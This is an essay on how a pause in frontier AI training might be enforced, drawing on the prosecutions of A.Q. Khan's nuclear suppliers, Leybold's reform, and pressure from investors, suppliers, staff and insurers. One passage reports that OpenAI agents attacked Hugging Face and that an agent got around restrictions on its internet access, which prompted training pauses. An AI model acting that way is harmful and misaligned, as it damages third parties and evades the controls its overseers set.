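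The United States had two warnings in 2026, and its government responded to both without imposing a binding rule. After Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Mythos in April, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only after they had been "proven safe". The result was the voluntary order of June. The hacking incidents then led to the voluntary Accord. But nobody is known to have died in these incidents, so they are weak evidence of how a government would react to a disaster with many victims.

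If a rival country's AI caused a disaster, the victim's government would probably want its own companies to go faster. A training pause would also require the leading countries to restrain themselves, and nuclear history gives another reason to doubt that they would. India's test in 1974, the discovery of Iraq's programme and the exposure of Khan all led governments to tighten controls on what other countries could buy, while the nuclear powers went on maintaining their own arsenals.

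A binding agreement would address the rivalry more directly. A government that fears being overtaken has less reason to shelter its companies if it can verify that the other side has stopped. Officials could also cite their obligations under the agreement when a powerful company asked for an exception. But the military and financial reasons for sheltering companies would remain, and a government could sign while hoping that its own company's secret training run went unnoticed. The argument also assumes that the government wants restraint enough to sign. Trump's statements give little sign of that, although his administration's talks with China at least provide a place to discuss restraint.

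### What the courts did to Khan's suppliers

A government that decided to enforce a pause would need to make a company's managers fear the consequences of defying it. Khan's suppliers had little to fear from the courts. In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein listed ten countries with prosecutions under way, including Japan and Spain. Many of these prosecutions had been slow to start, and some prosecutors did not know what foreign investigators had already learned about people in the prosecutors' own countries.

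South Africa dropped its charges against Johan Meyer, whose company had made equipment for the Libyan plant, in return for his cooperation. Gerhard Wisser, the German owner of another South African engineering firm, pleaded guilty in September 2007, three years after his arrest. He received an 18-year suspended sentence and three years of supervision. Daniel Geiges, the engineer who had worried about his pension, pleaded guilty a few months later and received a 13-year suspended sentence.

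In Germany, the first trial of Gotthard Lerch collapsed in 2006. A second ended in October 2008 with a sentence of five and a half years, including time already spent in custody. The Swiss case took longest. Urs Tinner, who had supervised the work at SCOPE in Malaysia, was convicted with his father and brother in 2012, eight years after his arrest. None of the three had to go back to prison. The Tinners had helped the CIA against the network, and in 2007 the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in the case, explaining that they included nuclear weapon designs.

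Prosecutors should find it easier to build a case against an AI company that defied a pause in its own country than against members of the Khan network. Most of the evidence would be in one country, and electricity bills and computer logs are harder to explain away than a drawing of an aluminium tube. The Tinner case is still a warning, because a government made it harder to prosecute people who had been useful to its ally. A developer whose models help intelligence agencies every day would have many more supporters in government than the Tinners did.

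### Leybold's reform

Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment, changed its behaviour without a long series of trials. Albright and Hinderstein describe the firm and its sister companies as major suppliers to secret nuclear weapons programmes, including those of Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan, until it reformed itself in the early 1990s. Its internal rules then put non-proliferation ahead of sales, and it became known for reporting suspicious enquiries to the authorities.

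The timing suggests that scandal and new law together drove the change. In 1989 the German public learned that German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. The government tightened its export rules and, from 1990, required exporters of sensitive goods to name a member of top management as personally responsible for compliance. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq found equipment from many German firms, including Leybold. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, or how much of the change was due to managers who thought the old trade was wrong.

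Leybold sold vacuum equipment to ordinary industry all over the world, so it could reform by turning away a few bad customers and keep its main business, which the scandal was putting at risk. A frontier developer that obeyed a pause could also keep selling its existing models, but it would give up the next model, which its investors are counting on. If it thought a rival was cheating, it might expect to lose its current customers too.

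Leybold's reform also could not control former employees. Lerch had worked there in the 1970s and early 1980s, long before he was accused of seeking centrifuge parts for Libya. An AI company that accepted a pause might similarly lose researchers to one that had not.

### Pressures on a frontier developer

Investors mostly push a developer to keep going. They financed Anthropic generously while its own government called it a security risk, and they would probably also tolerate a political quarrel over a pause. They would react differently to frozen bank accounts or a suspended stock listing, but only a government or an exchange can impose those.

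Cloud and chip suppliers can do the most damage to a developer, because it cannot train models without computers. But they rarely have a commercial reason to use this power. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be cutting off a large customer that it partly owns. Suppliers are therefore most useful when a government enforces a rule through them. Nvidia, for example, stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators asked for its records.

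A government can put pressure on a developer through its customers in the same way. During the Anthropic dispute, the Department of War asked contractors to certify that they were not using the company's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude now face legal and operational risks. A government enforcing a pause could ask its contractors to certify that they used no model trained above the cap. The requirement would reach businesses that had never dealt with the holdout's home state, as long as they wanted contracts from a government inside the pause.

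Staff at AI companies are in a better position to object than Khan's suppliers were. Perkovich recounts that Geiges feared reporting the Libyan work would make him a "pariah" whom no other employer would hire. A skilled AI researcher can usually find another job. But many own shares in their company, which give them a financial reason to stay, much as Geiges's pension did for him, and they may believe that their employer is safer than its rivals. CSIS finds that most of the rules it compared protect whistle-blowers, although New York's do not.

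Insurers probably matter least. Policies for company directors commonly exclude deliberate crimes, so a company could not insure its managers against prison for breaking a pause. An insurer could refuse to cover a reckless developer before any law applied, but a company with tens of billions of dollars can pay for many of its own losses.

Personal liability seems the most promising pressure on managers, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. It works only if prosecutors can show what a manager knew. SCOPE's managers escaped blame by pleading ignorance. The board committees in the White House Accord could make ignorance harder to plead at an AI company, because committee members would receive regular reports on training. A law would still have to make the training a crime, and the government would have to be willing to prosecute the head of a company it relied on.

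### Restraint that depends on rivals

Leading developers have said they would accept limits, but often only if their competitors do too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, used to promise that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

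Two days later, Amodei refused the Department of War's demands. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Keeping limits on military use cost Anthropic sales but did not stop it from building better models. A pause would have stopped that work, and Anthropic was not willing to let a rival take the lead while it waited.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators but made no such commitment on speed. Sam Altman agreed with the call to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the pledge on evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed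 its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

When companies did pause training, they were responding to their own problems. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and said it would resume when it was confident in new safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and later postponed its November pretraining run to January.

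These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop training at short notice and survive. They are weaker evidence that a developer would obey a long pause imposed by someone else, because each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and most of the pauses were too short for a rival to gain much.

If Anthropic and OpenAI mean what they say, they are not natural holdouts. A binding pause would give them the assurance they say they lack, that their competitors would stop too. It would also avoid a legal problem, since rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may violate competition law. A government might then need to force only one or two reluctant companies to comply. But because the promises depend on what competitors do, each reluctant company matters more. If Meta kept training, Anthropic could say that its condition had not been met, and OpenAI could say the same, citing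 both Meta and Anthropic.

Exemptions from a pause would create the same difficulty. Perkovich argues that the unequal nuclear order, in which some countries keep weapons they deny to others, gives people an excuse to break the rules and makes governments less willing to enforce them. Griffin, Khan's British supplier, used that inequality to defend his sales. If a pause stopped private companies but let military laboratories continue, a reluctant chief executive could make a similar but more respectable argument.
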